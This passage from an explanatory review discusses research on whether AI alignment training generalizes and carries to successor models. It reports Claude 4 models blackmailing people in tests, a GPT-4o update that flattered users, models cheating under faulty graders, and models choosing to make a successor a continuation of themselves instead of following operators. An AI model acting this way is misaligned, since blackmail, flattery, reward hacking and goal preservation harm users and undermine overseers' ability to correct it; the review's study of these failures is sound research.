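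Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, so good initial values may not protect a successor trained with a faulty grader.

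OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from similar training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a method that works at one company may not work at another.

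In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is therefore better evidence that values can carry over to new situations than that they usually do.

### Mistakes that developers have disclosed

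Similar problems have reached products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

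OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. The release was complete on April 25. After two days of user feedback and monitoring, the problem was clear, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

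The user trial favored the faulty model because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. An agent could make a similar mistake by testing its successor on the measure it had used as a reward.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests largely because nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations in which the AI had no tools. This training had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but not for models that act on their own. Anthropic found the problem when it assessed Claude 4's alignment during training, which it had not done for earlier models. The case weakens the argument that an AI could align a slightly better successor with the training methods that had worked on itself, since those methods can fail when a model starts doing a new kind of work.

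### Agents that choose a successor's values

In all of these cases, people trained the models or directed the training, and in most of the experiments they introduced the flaw deliberately. AI already does part of the work. For example, Claude wrote the advice data, but people chose the values and noticed when the first attempt to teach those values failed.

There seems to be no published experiment from 2026 in which an agent chose values for a successor, trained that successor and tested whether it had acquired them. The closest experiment may be Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but people chose the goal and how to measure success.

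Other studies only ask models what they would do. A multiple-choice question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has a model choose between aligning its successor with the official specification and secretly aligning it with its own values. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) also changed how models describe themselves by training five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goals. The dialogues contained no preferences or value judgments.

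Hao and Ho then asked the models how to configure a more capable successor. Before this training, the models chose 96% of the time to have the successor follow its human operator. Versions trained to identify with their goals, preferences or model family chose 43–48% of the time to make the successor a continuation of themselves. This offers some support for Omohundro's prediction that AIs will try to preserve their goals, and suggests that seemingly neutral training data can strengthen the tendency. But the models were choosing from a list in a hypothetical scenario, and nobody trained a successor.

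*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested agents over repeated rounds of work, giving each a written statement of values, such as openness or conservation. When agents could rewrite their statements in every round, the differences between groups on a programming benchmark shrank to about a third. The agents may have failed to preserve their values and converged on similar ones, but the benchmark measured performance, not values. Written values are also much easier to inspect and restore than values stored in a model's weights.
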